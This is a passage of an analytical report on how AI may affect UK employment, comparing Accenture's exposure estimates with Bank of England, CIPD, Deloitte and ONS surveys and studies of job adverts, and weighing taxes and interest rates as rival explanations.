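If AI leads insurers to lay off thousands of staff, other office workers may start saving in case they are next. Restaurants and shops then lose customers and cut jobs, even though AI has not changed their work. The Bank of England can prevent much of this second round of losses by lowering interest rates, which encourages households and firms to borrow and spend.

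If AI holds prices down, the Bank may be able to cut interest rates more freely and still meet its 2% inflation target. An investment boom could limit those cuts, since building data centres also uses workers, materials and electricity. Rate cuts take a year or more to have their full effect, and rates cannot go far below zero.

Monetary policy works best against job losses caused by weak spending. Lower interest rates can't retrain a claims handler as an electrician or move her to a town that is short of electricians. They also don't give an employer a reason to hire a person for a task that AI does more cheaply. If AI can meet most of the extra demand by itself, cheaper borrowing produces more output but few jobs. A survey that covers only whether employment will fall can't distinguish losses caused by weak spending from other losses.

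### Why 82% of hours is not 82% of jobs

Accenture estimates that AI could play a part in 82% of UK working hours. This figure measures exposure, the share of working time that AI could in principle do or assist, not the size of the displacement effect.

Accenture has published figures like this since the early days of ChatGPT. In 2023 it manually identified 200 language-related tasks and estimated that generative AI would affect 40% of working hours. It added in Fortune (2023) that this did not mean 40% of jobs would be lost, "far from it".

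*Work, workforce, workers*, published by Shook and Daugherty in January 2024, compared 22 countries and estimated that AI could automate or assist with 47% of working hours in the UK. This was the highest share, ahead of the US at 44% and India at 31%, because so many UK workers work with language and knowledge. AI could automate about half of the affected hours and help a person in the rest. The share varied far more between industries than between countries, from 72% in capital markets to 24% in consumer goods.

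In its UK report that October, Accenture explained how it makes such estimates. It took 19,000 tasks from O*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation, and identified the linguistic ones, which were the only tasks that could count as exposed to AI. It judged whether AI could automate each linguistic task or would need a person to oversee it, for example to approve legal content. It then added up the time that workers in each occupation spend on exposed tasks, and used official employment figures to calculate totals for regions and industries.

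Accenture used a different test for the 82%. It assessed how risky or unpredictable each task is and how far it depends on human judgement, accountability and unwritten knowledge. It then matched tasks to the kinds of AI that might do them, including physical machines, and added up the time. This exposure is theoretical except for the 21% of hours for which Accenture found evidence of AI use.

Stacking shelves could count in 2026 but not in 2024, however good the robots were, because only linguistic tasks counted then. Accenture does not say how much of the 35-point rise comes from this change, but the definition clearly makes a large difference. *The age of co-intelligence* (2026), a summary of another Accenture report by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says AI agents will affect just over 50% of working hours on average. That figure covers only agents and is not specific to the UK.

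Even with a fixed definition of exposure, jobs that are more exposed to AI are not necessarily more likely to be displaced. If AI can assist a solicitor in 90% of her hours and makes her 10% faster in each of them, it saves about 8% of her time. If only 30% of a clerk's work is exposed, but AI can do all of that part by itself, it saves 30% of the clerk's time. The clerk's job is at much greater risk even though the solicitor's is three times as exposed.

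Accenture's 2024 estimates for the public sector show that the share of working time exposed to AI is much larger than the share saved. Outside healthcare, generative AI could enhance 47% of hours but raise productivity by only 14–20%. If the government took all of that gain as job cuts, it would need 12–20% fewer staff, depending on how Accenture defines the gain. It could instead use the time to clear backlogs. The 2026 report gives no equivalent productivity figure for the 82%.

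The time saved also has to add up to a whole job before an employer can cut one. If AI frees 30% of each clerk's time, an office with ten clerks can reorganise the work and manage with seven. A small firm with one clerk will probably give her other work to do, unless she agrees to go part-time.

News reports often skip these steps. Insurance Times (2025) reported that generative AI "could replace 71% of working hours" in UK insurance, but that figure, which came from Accenture, includes hours that AI would assist as well as hours it would automate.

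### Would AI do the new tasks too?

Economists who expect employment to remain steady point out that earlier machines also took over much work, and people moved to other jobs. Bessen concluded that automation might not cause mass unemployment, though it may force workers into new industries and occupations that need different skills. The main objection is that each earlier machine could do only a few things. A power loom could weave, but it could not repair looms, keep the mill's accounts or sell the cloth, so people did that work. An AI system that can learn many kinds of work may be able to do a new task almost as soon as the task exists.

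Accenture's report presents monitoring AI agents as one of the new human roles, but five pages later it advises companies to deploy "purpose-built monitoring agents" that can detect problems and escalate them without waiting for a person to review them. If companies take that advice, AI will do much of the new work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the displacement effect continues but the reinstatement effect weakens, because new tasks raise demand for labour only when people have an advantage over machines in doing them.

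The usual reply is that people can have a comparative advantage even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce £100 of design work or £20 of bookkeeping, while an hour of a person's time can produce £10 of design work or £15 of bookkeeping. If computing is scarce, a company that uses an hour of it on bookkeeping produces £80 less than if it had used that hour on design, so it does better to save the computing for design and pay a person to do the bookkeeping.

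This reply is correct, but it doesn't mean people will earn a decent wage. If computing becomes so plentiful that an hour costs £5, AI can do £15 worth of bookkeeping for £3.75. A person would have to work for less than £3.75 an hour to compete, which is far below the minimum wage, so the company could not legally hire her. How long people keep this advantage depends on how scarce computing remains.

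Other work may stay with people because customers want a person. Few parents would leave a toddler with even a very good robot, and audiences still pay to watch human chess players although computers play better. The law may also require a human to take responsibility for a decision. Public opinion currently supports that, as 68% of the employees in Accenture's survey were uncomfortable with AI agents making higher-impact decisions. Such preferences could protect a lot of jobs, but they may weaken as people get used to the technology or see how much cheaper it is.

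AI's mistakes also keep people in work. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 61% of the time, so someone has to check the result. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 95%. Jobs that depend on checking AI's work are therefore vulnerable to small improvements in its reliability.

Historical evidence can't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about whether AI resembles earlier technologies. Yotzov and colleagues advise caution about forecasts based mainly on historical analogies if AI is unprecedented, and they are equally wary of theoretical models that lack good data. The pessimists' case is easier to make over the ten years covered by Accenture's finding, because it doesn't require AI to take over every new task permanently. If people need three years to train for a new kind of work and AI can do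 it after two, few will finish training before the job has gone.

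## Do other surveys of employers say the same?

In other surveys, British employers also expect AI to reduce jobs on balance, but most of the cuts they expect are small. About a fifth of employers expect AI to cut their own headcount within a year, compared with about half of finance chiefs at major companies. In the most careful of these surveys, British executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years.

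### The Bank of England's panel

That average comes from the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's monthly survey of senior executives at UK businesses. Yotzov and colleagues used the panel between November 2025 and January 2026 for the British part of their four-country study. They asked executives in each country the same questions about AI.

The Decision Maker Panel's recruitment is better documented than Accenture's. Its recruiters pick firms at random from those with at least ten employees, then phone to confirm each respondent's job before adding them to the online panel. More than 90% of respondents are chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers, and almost two-thirds are finance directors. The Bank doesn't pay respondents, so people have little reason to pose as executives. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found impostors can make up to 80% of respondents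 in paid online surveys of specialised groups.

Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives how AI had affected headcount at their own businesses over the past three years, then "how do you expect this to affect your number of employees" over the next three. The five possible answers ranged from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%.

Across the four countries, 63% expected no effect, 18% expected a cut of less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger one. The remaining 11% or so expected AI to add staff. To average these answers, Yotzov and colleagues counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, which gave the expected fall of 0.7%.

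The 0.7% average understates the cut expected in Britain, which is twice as large. The average weights each country by its number of responses, and about 2,500 of the nearly 6,000 came from Germany, where executives expected almost no change in headcount.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | +1.86% | −1.36% | +0.50% |
| US | +2.25% | −1.19% | +1.06% |
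| Germany | +0.87% | −0.06% | +0.81% |
| Australia | +0.92% | +0.05% | +0.96% |
| All four | +1.44% | −0.68% | +0.76% |

American executives expected AI to raise productivity more than British executives did, but they expected slightly smaller job cuts because they also expected a larger increase in output. The expected extra output would save nearly half of the jobs that higher productivity would otherwise remove at American firms, compared with about a quarter at British firms.

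For a British firm with 1,000 employees, the average cut means about 14 fewer jobs after three years. Much of that could happen without dismissals. In January 2026 the Bank asked some of the executives who expected a fall how it would happen. They attributed around two-thirds of it to hiring fewer people and the rest to more people leaving.

Of the British respondents, 89% said AI had made no difference to their headcount over the past three years. The average effect was a fall of 0.14%, about a tenth of the fall they expect over the next three years.

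The industries that expect AI to cut the most jobs are not the ones that expect the largest productivity gains. British information and communications firms expect AI to raise productivity by 2.8%, more than any other industry, but to cut employment by 1.3%, which is about average. Hotels and restaurants expect a productivity gain of only 1.2% and a job cut of 1.8%. Together, these figures imply that AI would reduce their output by about 0.6%, but it is hard to see why AI would reduce a restaurant's sales. Some of these executives may have included job cuts that they would make anyway because of wage costs.

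Larger firms expect deeper job cuts. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that in Britain the expected cut is about 0.4 percentage points larger at a firm with 1,000 employees than at one with 100. A survey of big companies will therefore produce more pessimistic results than a survey of all employers, even if both are accurate.

Executives can tell in advance which firms will grow faster, but they overestimate the differences. Across about 40,000 one-year forecasts of staff growth, firms that expected to grow by 10 percentage points more than others grew by 4.7 points more. The AI forecasts will be harder to check, because a firm's records show how many people it employs, not how many it would have employed without AI.

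The respondents also have limited experience with AI. Those in Britain used it for an average of 1.4 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. They know their own businesses well, but many are guessing what AI will be able to do there in three years.

### Personnel managers and finance chiefs

The Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development (CIPD), the professional body for human resources staff, surveys more than 2,000 UK employers every quarter. In the autumn edition of its *Labour Market Outlook* (2026), 21% of employers expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next 12 months, while 61% expected it to make no difference.

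The CIPD also reports that 25% of employers who know their organisation uses AI expect cuts. These employers make up 83% of the total, so the 25% equals about 21% of all employers. Employers who don't know of any AI use therefore add almost nothing to the number expecting cuts.

Deloitte (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, surveys the finance chiefs of major UK companies every quarter. In its autumn survey, a much higher share, 52%, expected to cut headcount in the next year because of AI, according to The Straits Times.

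Only 66 finance chiefs took part in Deloitte's survey, so its 52% represents about 34 people. With a margin of error of 12 percentage points, the true share could plausibly be between 40% and 64%. Even 40% is almost twice the CIPD's 21%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two surveys.

Company size probably explains much of the difference. Of Deloitte's 66 respondents, 37 came from the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, which together contain 350 of the largest companies on the London stock market. The CIPD's sample is meant to represent employers of every size. In the CIPD's *Labour Market Outlook* (2025), from the previous autumn, 26% of large private firms expected AI to reduce their headcount, compared with 17% of private firms overall.

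Finance chiefs' focus on savings does not seem to explain the difference, because finance directors also make up most of the Decision Maker Panel, and most of them do not expect AI to change their headcount even over three years. The median firm in the Bank's recruitment sample has only about 100 employees.

The Straits Times ignored this difference when it put "more than half of British firms" in its headline. Most British firms are small, and Deloitte did not survey them.

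The CIPD's survey also helps interpret Accenture's trend. The share expecting cuts was nine percentage points higher among large private firms than among private firms overall, so the gap between large and small firms must be wider still. This fits the rough estimate that leaving out small firms added about four points to Accenture's 2026 result.

Only a third of Deloitte's finance chiefs thought AI would help to increase profit margins in the next year. Since 52% expected AI to cut headcount, at least 19% must expect it to do so without raising margins. They may expect to spend the savings on the AI itself, which would make it close to the "so-so" technology that Acemoglu and Restrepo warned about. Or they may expect competition to force them to pass the savings on to customers, which would be better for jobs elsewhere. These cases have quite different consequences for national employment,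 but the 52% figure does not separate them.

More cuts may come, since 67% of the finance chiefs said they had achieved only a quarter of the changes they ultimately expect from AI.

### Do the heaviest users expect the biggest cuts?

In the CIPD's results, the heaviest users of AI have the firmest views about jobs, as we would expect if AI agents explain the growing pessimism. Among employers that have deeply integrated AI into their work, 44% expect it to reduce headcount in the next year, about twice the share among all employers. The same group is also the most likely to expect AI to create jobs, at 17%.

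This does not prove that experience with AI leads employers to expect cuts. Large private employers are the most likely to have integrated AI deeply, and large firms expect more cuts anyway. Some employers may also have adopted AI because they wanted to reduce their wage bill. But if experience is even part of the reason, the overall share expecting cuts should rise as more employers move beyond experiments. Currently, 40% of employers describe their use of AI as ad hoc and experimental.

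The CIPD also asked employers in 2025 how large their cuts would be. Of those who expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, 26% expected to lose more than a tenth of their workforce. This raises a doubt about the averages from Yotzov and colleagues, who counted every cut above 5% as 7.5%.

The average depends heavily on the assumption that firms expecting large cuts expect to lose 7.5% of their staff. In the four-country results, these firms make up 8% of the total and contribute 0.6 percentage points to the average expected fall of 0.7%. If they expected to lose 15% of their staff, they would contribute 1.2 points, and the average expected fall would be about 1.3%.

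The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Small employers push up the CIPD's 26%, because losing one person from a staff of eight is a cut of more than a tenth. The Decision Maker Panel recruits only firms with at least ten employees and gives larger firms more weight in its results. But the CIPD's employers looked only one year ahead, and firms have more time to make deep cuts over three years. The British average of 1.4% could easily be too low for the same reason.

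### A global figure from 2024

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (January 2026) reported that about 54% of executives worldwide expect AI to "displace a large number of existing jobs". The similarity to Accenture's 49% is mostly superficial, because the answer those executives chose is about displacement, not net job losses. The Forum's own summary leaves out the words "a large number", which makes the answer sound weaker than it was.

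The Forum surveyed more than 10,000 executives in 2024, so its data are closer in time to Accenture's earlier result of one-third than to the 49%.

Respondents could choose several statements and chose about two and a half on average. Only 24% chose the statement that AI will create a large number of new jobs. Between 31% and 54% of executives expected a lot of displacement but did not mention a lot of new jobs, depending on how many chose both statements. The share who expected net job losses might be in this range, but an executive who left out new jobs may have thought other effects more important.

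The executives' views on who would benefit from AI may matter more for employment, since profits tend to support less spending than wages or lower prices do. Of the executives, 45% expected AI to increase profit margins, 30% expected goods and services to become more affordable, and only 12% expected higher wages.

### Why the percentages differ so much

The surveys below are in order of fieldwork. Questions without quotation marks are paraphrases.

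| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Nation or own firm | Horizon | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 2024 | Over 10,000 executives worldwide | Jobs in general | Not given | Will AI "displace a large number of existing jobs"? | 54% yes |
| CIPD | Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,019 UK personnel managers and other decision-makers | Own firm | 1 year | Will AI reduce headcount? | 17% yes |
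| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | Own firm | 3 years | How will AI affect your "number of employees"? | 26% expect a cut; average change −0.7% (UK −1.4%) |
| Accenture | Feb–March 2026 | 395 executives in Great Britain | Nation | 10 years | Will AI reduce national employment? | 49% yes |
| Deloitte, in The Straits Times | Sept–Oct 2026 | 66 finance chiefs of major UK companies | Own firm | 1 year | Will AI reduce headcount? | 52% yes |
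| CIPD | Autumn 2026 | Over 2,000 UK employers | Own firm | 1 year | Will AI reduce headcount? | 21% yes (25% where employers know of AI use) |

Only Accenture asked about total national employment, and only Yotzov and colleagues calculated an average change. The other results are shares of respondents, in which a company that expects to lose ten people counts the same as one that expects to lose a thousand.

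A small example shows how much the survey question matters. Suppose ten firms employ 100 people each. Over the next three years, AI leads four of them to cut two jobs each and a fifth to cut six. A sixth firm replaces three bookkeepers with software and hires three salespeople. Nothing changes at the other four. Total employment falls from 1,000 to 986, or by 1.4%, the average fall that British executives expect.

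Now suppose that all ten executives foresee this perfectly, and that only two of the firms will make their cuts in the first year. A pollster could get any of these results:

| Question to the ten executives | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Will AI reduce total employment across the ten firms? | 100% |
| Will AI displace any jobs at your firm? | 60% |
| Will AI reduce your headcount within three years? | 50% |
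| Will AI reduce your headcount within one year? | 20% |
| Will AI reduce your headcount by more than 5%? | 10% |

All these answers are correct, but a headline saying that half of executives expect AI to cut jobs at their firms would alarm most readers much more than one saying that AI will reduce employment by 1.4%.

Real executives can't see one another's plans, so they disagree about total employment. Accenture's 49% therefore means something different from the percentages in surveys that ask employers about their own firms. Accenture's respondents were all predicting whether AI will have reduced British employment by 2036, so if the 49% are right, everyone who predicted no change or a rise is wrong. The 21% of employers who expect a cut at their own firm and the 79% who don't can all be right, because each is predicting a different firm's employment.

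Accenture found that 49% of UK executives expect AI to reduce national employment, while 21% of respondents in the CIPD's survey and 26% in the four-country results expect it to reduce their own headcount. Perhaps many executives think the losses will happen mostly at other firms. The different time periods could also explain the gap. Accenture asked about ten years and the other two surveys about one and three, and an executive who expects no cuts by 2028 may well expect some by 2036. A pollster would have to ask the same executives about their own firms and the country over the same period to separate the two explanations.

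Employees' answers suggest that this distinction matters. In Accenture's survey, employees were more likely than executives to expect a significant fall in national employment. But the roughly 3,000 American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to increase their own employers' headcount by about 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a 1.2% cut. People may expect AI to reduce jobs nationally but not at their own workplace. The two groups of employees live in different countries, though, so national differences could also explain the contrast.

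In this case the executives probably know more than their staff, because they decide how many people to hire. If most of the reduction comes from leaving vacancies unfilled, staff may not notice it for some time.

The other surveys give little indication of how large a fall in national employment the 49% expect. If British firms cut 1.4% of their jobs every three years, they would employ about 4.5% fewer people after ten years. This figure only illustrates the scale and is not a forecast, because it assumes a steady pace of cuts and leaves out jobs at new firms.

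### Did other employers become more pessimistic too?

British executives in the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel also came to expect larger cuts to employment from AI. Between February and April 2025, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.8% over three years. By the winter, this had grown to 1.4%. The increase makes it more likely that the rise in Accenture's figure reflects a real change of opinion. The panel is a better test of this than Accenture's two surveys because the Bank put the same questions to the same panel both times.

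Over the same period, the productivity gain they expected rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, while the implied gain in output, if anything, slipped from about 0.7% to 0.5%. Executives expected the extra productivity to come from employing fewer people rather than from selling more.

The CIPD's results moved in the same direction after Accenture's survey. In autumn 2025, 17% of employers expected AI to cut their headcount within a year. It is unclear whether the 17% covers all employers or only the 76% that allowed staff to use AI, so the comparable 2026 figure could be either 21% or 25%, a rise of four or eight points. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be under three points in either case.

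General gloom about the economy could explain some of the pessimism in Accenture's 2026 survey. In the second half of March 2026, just as Accenture was finishing its fieldwork, Deloitte found that a net 79% of finance chiefs expected UK companies to reduce hiring (the share expecting a fall minus the share expecting a rise). They were much more worried about energy prices and interest rates than they had been in December, and the share who called cost control a strong priority had risen from 51% to 68%. Executives who are gloomy about the economy may give gloomier answers about AI, even when the question concerns the next ten years.

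This sudden worsening can't explain the change in the Decision Maker Panel, which had already happened by January. Higher payroll taxes are not a good explanation either, since the government announced them in October 2024, before executives first answered the Bank's questions.

Firms' use of AI did increase between the Bank's two surveys. The share using at least one AI technology rose from 61% to 71%. The share of executives who never used AI at work fell from 45% to 25%, and executives' average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. They still had little experience with AI, but the increase makes a new view of the technology a more likely cause than a worse view of the economy.

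## Has AI reduced employment in Britain so far?

AI has probably reduced employment in Britain already, but by too little to stand out in the national figures. Most employers that use AI do not report any effect on their headcount. Job adverts have fallen furthest in the occupations where AI could do the most work, although higher taxes on employment, higher interest rates and weak demand also discouraged hiring for much of the same period.

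### What employers report

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, asks businesses about AI in its fortnightly Business Insights and Conditions Survey. Its 8 October bulletin, *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), reportedly found that 38% of businesses with ten or more staff use AI, and that 6% of these users had cut headcount because of AI, while under 1% had increased it.

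Out of every 1,000 businesses of this size, about 380 use AI. About 23 of those (6%) have cut staff because of it, and fewer than four have added any.

The 2.3% is a share of businesses, so it doesn't show what share of jobs was lost. Suppose the 1,000 businesses employ 60,000 people. If each of the 23 loses three people, 69 jobs are lost, or about 0.1% of the total. If one of the 23 instead cuts 500 of its 5,000 staff and the other 22 still lose three each, 566 jobs are lost, or nearly 1%.

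*Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (ONS, July 2026) reports that only about half of businesses said AI had no effect on their headcount. Many of the rest were unsure or thought the question did not apply to them. Among businesses that use AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change, 6% a cut and 1% an increase. The other 30% gave no clear answer.

The share of businesses with ten or more staff that use AI has grown quickly, from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The ONS's figures for businesses of all sizes are lower because very small firms use AI less. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025) shows that this share rose from 20% in June 2025 to 23% in September, and the January 2026 edition shows that it reached 25% in December.

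The share of AI-using businesses that have cut staff has not clearly risen. It was 4% in December 2025, and The Next Web, a technology news site, gave the same figure in its coverage of the ONS's June data. More businesses are cutting staff because of AI, mainly because more businesses use it. The effect could still be growing among experienced users while the overall share stays at 4%, because new adopters have had little time to change anything.

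Most of this use is also limited. Businesses that use AI had an average of 1.4 types of AI technology in 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026. Among those with ten or more staff, only 10% said they used AI extensively.

About 40% of medium-sized and large businesses told the ONS that they were training or retraining existing staff to bring in AI skills, while about 10% were automating or replacing roles. Replacing a role does not always reduce headcount, because the person who did it may move to other work in the same business. However, only 11% of businesses with ten or more staff had given AI training to more than half their workforce.

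The ONS survey leaves out finance and insurance, public administration, state schools and the NHS. Finance is the most serious omission, because 84% of people in the industry work in the third of occupations most exposed to AI, according to *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog. Only 26.7% of the businesses the ONS approached in June replied, although that still gave it 38,637 responses.

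### Off-the-shelf tools and bespoke systems

Smaller firms report much the same. The British Chambers of Commerce, a business network, surveyed 668 firms in January and February 2026 and analysed the results with the University of Essex. Among smaller firms that used AI, 95% said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year and 86% said job roles had not changed, according to *Major jump in tech adoption* (2026), a press release from the university's Institute for Social and Economic Research (ISER).

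Firms with bespoke AI systems were much more likely than the average user to have cut staff. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026), the technical paper on the survey, separates the 298 firms that used only generic tools such as ChatGPT from the 65 that had AI systems built or adapted for them. About 3% of the generic users (roughly nine firms) had reduced staff because of AI, compared with roughly a fifth of the bespoke users (about 13 firms). More than half of the firms that made cuts were therefore bespoke users, although this group made up less than a fifth of all users.

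With only 65 bespoke users, the margin of error on their 20% is about ten percentage points. Even 10% would be well above 3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the bespoke systems may not have caused the cuts. A company that has already decided to shrink its accounts department may commission software to make that possible, and it would appear in the data as a bespoke user that cut staff. Bharier and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time cannot separate the two explanations.

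If the systems did cause the cuts, the ONS's steady 4% is not very reassuring, because it mostly describes businesses that have not yet adopted the kind of AI that affects jobs. More than 90% of AI users in the Chambers survey said AI had not changed their staffing in the past 12 months, but only 77% expected no effect in the next 12.

The survey also suggests that retraining may not mean jobs are safe. Among firms using AI, 14% of those planning AI training expected AI to reduce headcount, compared with 4% of those without training plans. Some firms seem to train the people they keep while letting others go.

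These percentages describe the firms that replied, not all small British firms. The Chambers surveyed its own members, who are more often manufacturers and less often based in London than firms in general. Bharier and colleagues did not weight the main results to correct for this, but when they applied weights as a check, the main patterns hardly changed.

By December 2026, 72% of firms in a newer Chambers survey of more than 1,300 were using AI. According to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026), 67% of the firms using AI said it saved their employees time, and 29% put the saving at five hours a week or more. If five hours is the total for the whole firm, it is only about a seventh of one full-time job.

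### Do heavy users of AI hire more?

A European Central Bank survey of 5,000 firms found that heavy users of AI were more likely to hire, and Raconteur cited this as a reason for optimism about jobs. The survey covered the euro area, not Britain, and the result does not necessarily mean that AI creates jobs, because firms that are growing anyway may be more likely both to hire and to buy new technology.

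In the Chambers survey, 65% of firms that expected to grow used AI, compared with 45% of those that expected to contract. In a hypothetical group of 100 growing firms and 100 shrinking ones with those rates of use, 110 firms would use AI and 90 would not. If 60% of the growing firms and 20% of the shrinking ones hired, whether or not they used AI, then 48 of the users (44%) would hire, compared with 32 of the non-users (36%). Users would be eight percentage points more likely to hire, even though AI had no effect on any firm's decision.

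Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing firms with similar growth prospects, but managers often know things about next year's orders that surveys don't record. Even if AI did cause the extra hiring, the firms using it might be taking customers from rivals that then shrink, as happened with robots in French manufacturing.

A small group in the Chambers data fits the optimistic account. About 3.5% of AI users, or roughly 13 firms, said AI did at least as much of their work as people did. None of them had reduced staff in the past year, and they were more likely than other users to expect to hire. They were mostly small, fast-growing firms that seem to have built their business around AI from the start. Such firms have few jobs to cut, and their answers would not show their effect on jobs at older competitors.

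The accountancy firm BDO found that investment in new capabilities was helping to increase headcount at 36% of 500 mid-sized businesses, Business Quarter reported. Those capabilities include other technology as well as AI, so the figure doesn't isolate AI's effect.

### Comparing more and less exposed work

Employer surveys rely on managers to judge whether AI caused a change in headcount. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by comparing work that AI could do with work it could not.

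*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) covers British firms and occupations between 2021 and 2025. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, explained his method in an interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026). He began with estimates of the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could do in about half the time. He averaged these across each firm's employees to measure the firm's exposure, then compared more and less exposed firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

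This method is called difference-in-differences. If the two groups followed similar paths before ChatGPT and diverged afterwards, the gap is an estimate of AI's effect. According to PoliticsHome, a political news site, highly exposed firms reduced employment by 4.5% on average, almost entirely in junior posts. Klein Teeselink found that pay and hiring also fell, and that the effects were concentrated in high-wage industries and occupations.

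The 4.5% is relative to less exposed firms. Suppose two firms start with 100 staff each, and the less exposed one grows to 110 while the highly exposed one grows to 105. The highly exposed firm is then 4.5% smaller than the other, even though both have grown. Multiplying 4.5% by the number of people at exposed firms would therefore not give the number of jobs Britain has lost.

The similar paths before ChatGPT make it less likely that exposed firms were already in decline, but they don't rule out another shock that hit the same firms at about the same time. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and ChatGPT was released midway through that period. Technology and finance companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, are sensitive to interest rates.

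Klein Teeselink doubts that his results prove that AI is automating jobs. He told Singh that firms might instead be hiring fewer people because they don't know whether they will need them in a few years. In that case AI would still be the cause, but the jobs might come back if the technology disappointed.

Two studies of job adverts suggest that AI has reduced hiring. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) scored British occupations by the tasks that generative AI could affect. By the second quarter of 2025, vacancies were about 5.5% lower than they would have been if the earlier relationship between exposure and hiring had continued. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation, warned on its blog that the study does not control for changes to National Insurance, the payroll tax. This is a serious problem for that quarter because employers' National Insurance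 rose in April 2025, its first month.

Schlicht combined several published scores of exposure to AI and compared them with growth in online job adverts across 26 groups of occupations. The most exposed third of occupations lost 15% of their adverts, the middle third 10% and the least exposed third 6%. Adverts for customer service jobs fell by 23% and those for administrative jobs by 22%. The rank correlation between exposure and advert growth was −0.70, where −1 would mean that ranking occupations by exposure gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by advert growth.

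Job adverts fell even in the least exposed third, where AI is an unlikely cause. If a general slowdown reduced adverts by 6% in every group, AI would account for at most nine points of the 15% fall in the most exposed group. The shift to remote work during the pandemic could explain some of those nine points, because it affected many of the exposed office jobs. Schlicht notes that remote work makes junior staff more expensive to train, which could reduce hiring in these occupations even without AI.

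The pattern also disappears when Schlicht compares industries instead of occupations, with a correlation of just 0.08. She attributes this to industries mixing very different jobs. Professional services, for instance, includes both accountants and building services staff. Her explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence depends on how researchers group jobs. She concludes that it would be "premature" to attribute the decline in hiring to AI with confidence.

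King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports a larger study, in which Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed job adverts in 39 countries. They found that postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. This helps to exclude purely British causes, such as a tax, but not interest rates, which rose in much of the world at about the same time.

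The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of AI use to official employment records to study actual chatbot adoption. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and workers reported benefits, but neither earnings nor recorded hours had changed, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. If AI use were already reducing employment substantially, the reduction should have appeared in these records.

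The Danish and British results can both be right. Danish employers may have responded differently, or British employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expect AI to do, which would affect exposed occupations whether or not a firm uses AI. Or exposure scores may pick out office jobs that would have had a few bad years even without AI.

### What the national figures show

Britain's employment rate was 75.4% in July to September 2026, up from 75.1% a year earlier, according to Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) for the Learning and Work Institute. *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that unemployment fell to 4.6% and the number of people in work rose by an estimated 155,000. The ONS warned that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain.

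Vacancies were much weaker, falling to 690,000 in August to October, the lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). A provisional estimate also showed 34,000 fewer employees on payrolls in October. Employers seem to be keeping their existing staff but hiring few new people.

These figures make a very large loss of jobs to AI unlikely. Morgan Stanley surveyed firms in five industries exposed to AI that had used it for at least a year, and the British ones attributed net job losses of 8% over 12 months to AI (Carrier Management, 2026). If such firms employed a fifth of Britain's roughly 34 million workers, an 8% loss would be about 540,000 jobs in a year. Other employers would have had to add more jobs than that for employment to rise as it did.

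A small loss would not show up in the national employment figures. If the 0.14% fall that British executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues applied to everyone in work, it would amount to about 48,000 jobs over three years, less than a third of the estimated rise in employment in the latest quarter. Employment could also have risen more without AI.

### Taxes, interest rates and weak demand

In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the annual salary threshold for paying it from £9,100 to £5,000. The lower threshold made the increase proportionally largest for low-paid and part-time jobs.

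| Annual pay | Tax before | Tax after | Rise in pay plus tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,000 | £400 | £1,050 | 5.2% |
| £25,000 | £2,194 | £3,000 | 3.0% |
| £60,000 | £7,024 | £8,250 | 1.8% |

The tax rise and AI should therefore affect different jobs. Hospitality and retail, which employ many low-paid and part-time workers, lost 140,000 jobs in the year to autumn 2026, according to the Learning and Work Institute. Few of those jobs consist mainly of tasks that a chatbot could do, so higher labour costs are a better explanation than AI. The tax is a poor explanation for Klein Teeselink's results, because the gap he found was in high-wage work and began to open more than two years before the tax rose. Customer service is harder to judge, since much of it is both low-paid and highly exposed to AI.

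Labour costs probably contributed to the recent fall in vacancies too. The decline was concentrated in small businesses, which are the least likely to use AI, and The Irish Times' *UK unemployment falls to lowest in a year but vacancies slide* (2026) named increased labour costs as a factor. However, the rise in employers' National Insurance may matter less for many of the smallest employers than increases in the minimum wage, because the government also increased the allowance that exempts them from some or all of the tax.

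Interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom best explain why the decline started. Vacancies peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and have nearly halved since. AI can't have caused the first part of that fall, though it may have prevented a recovery in some occupations.

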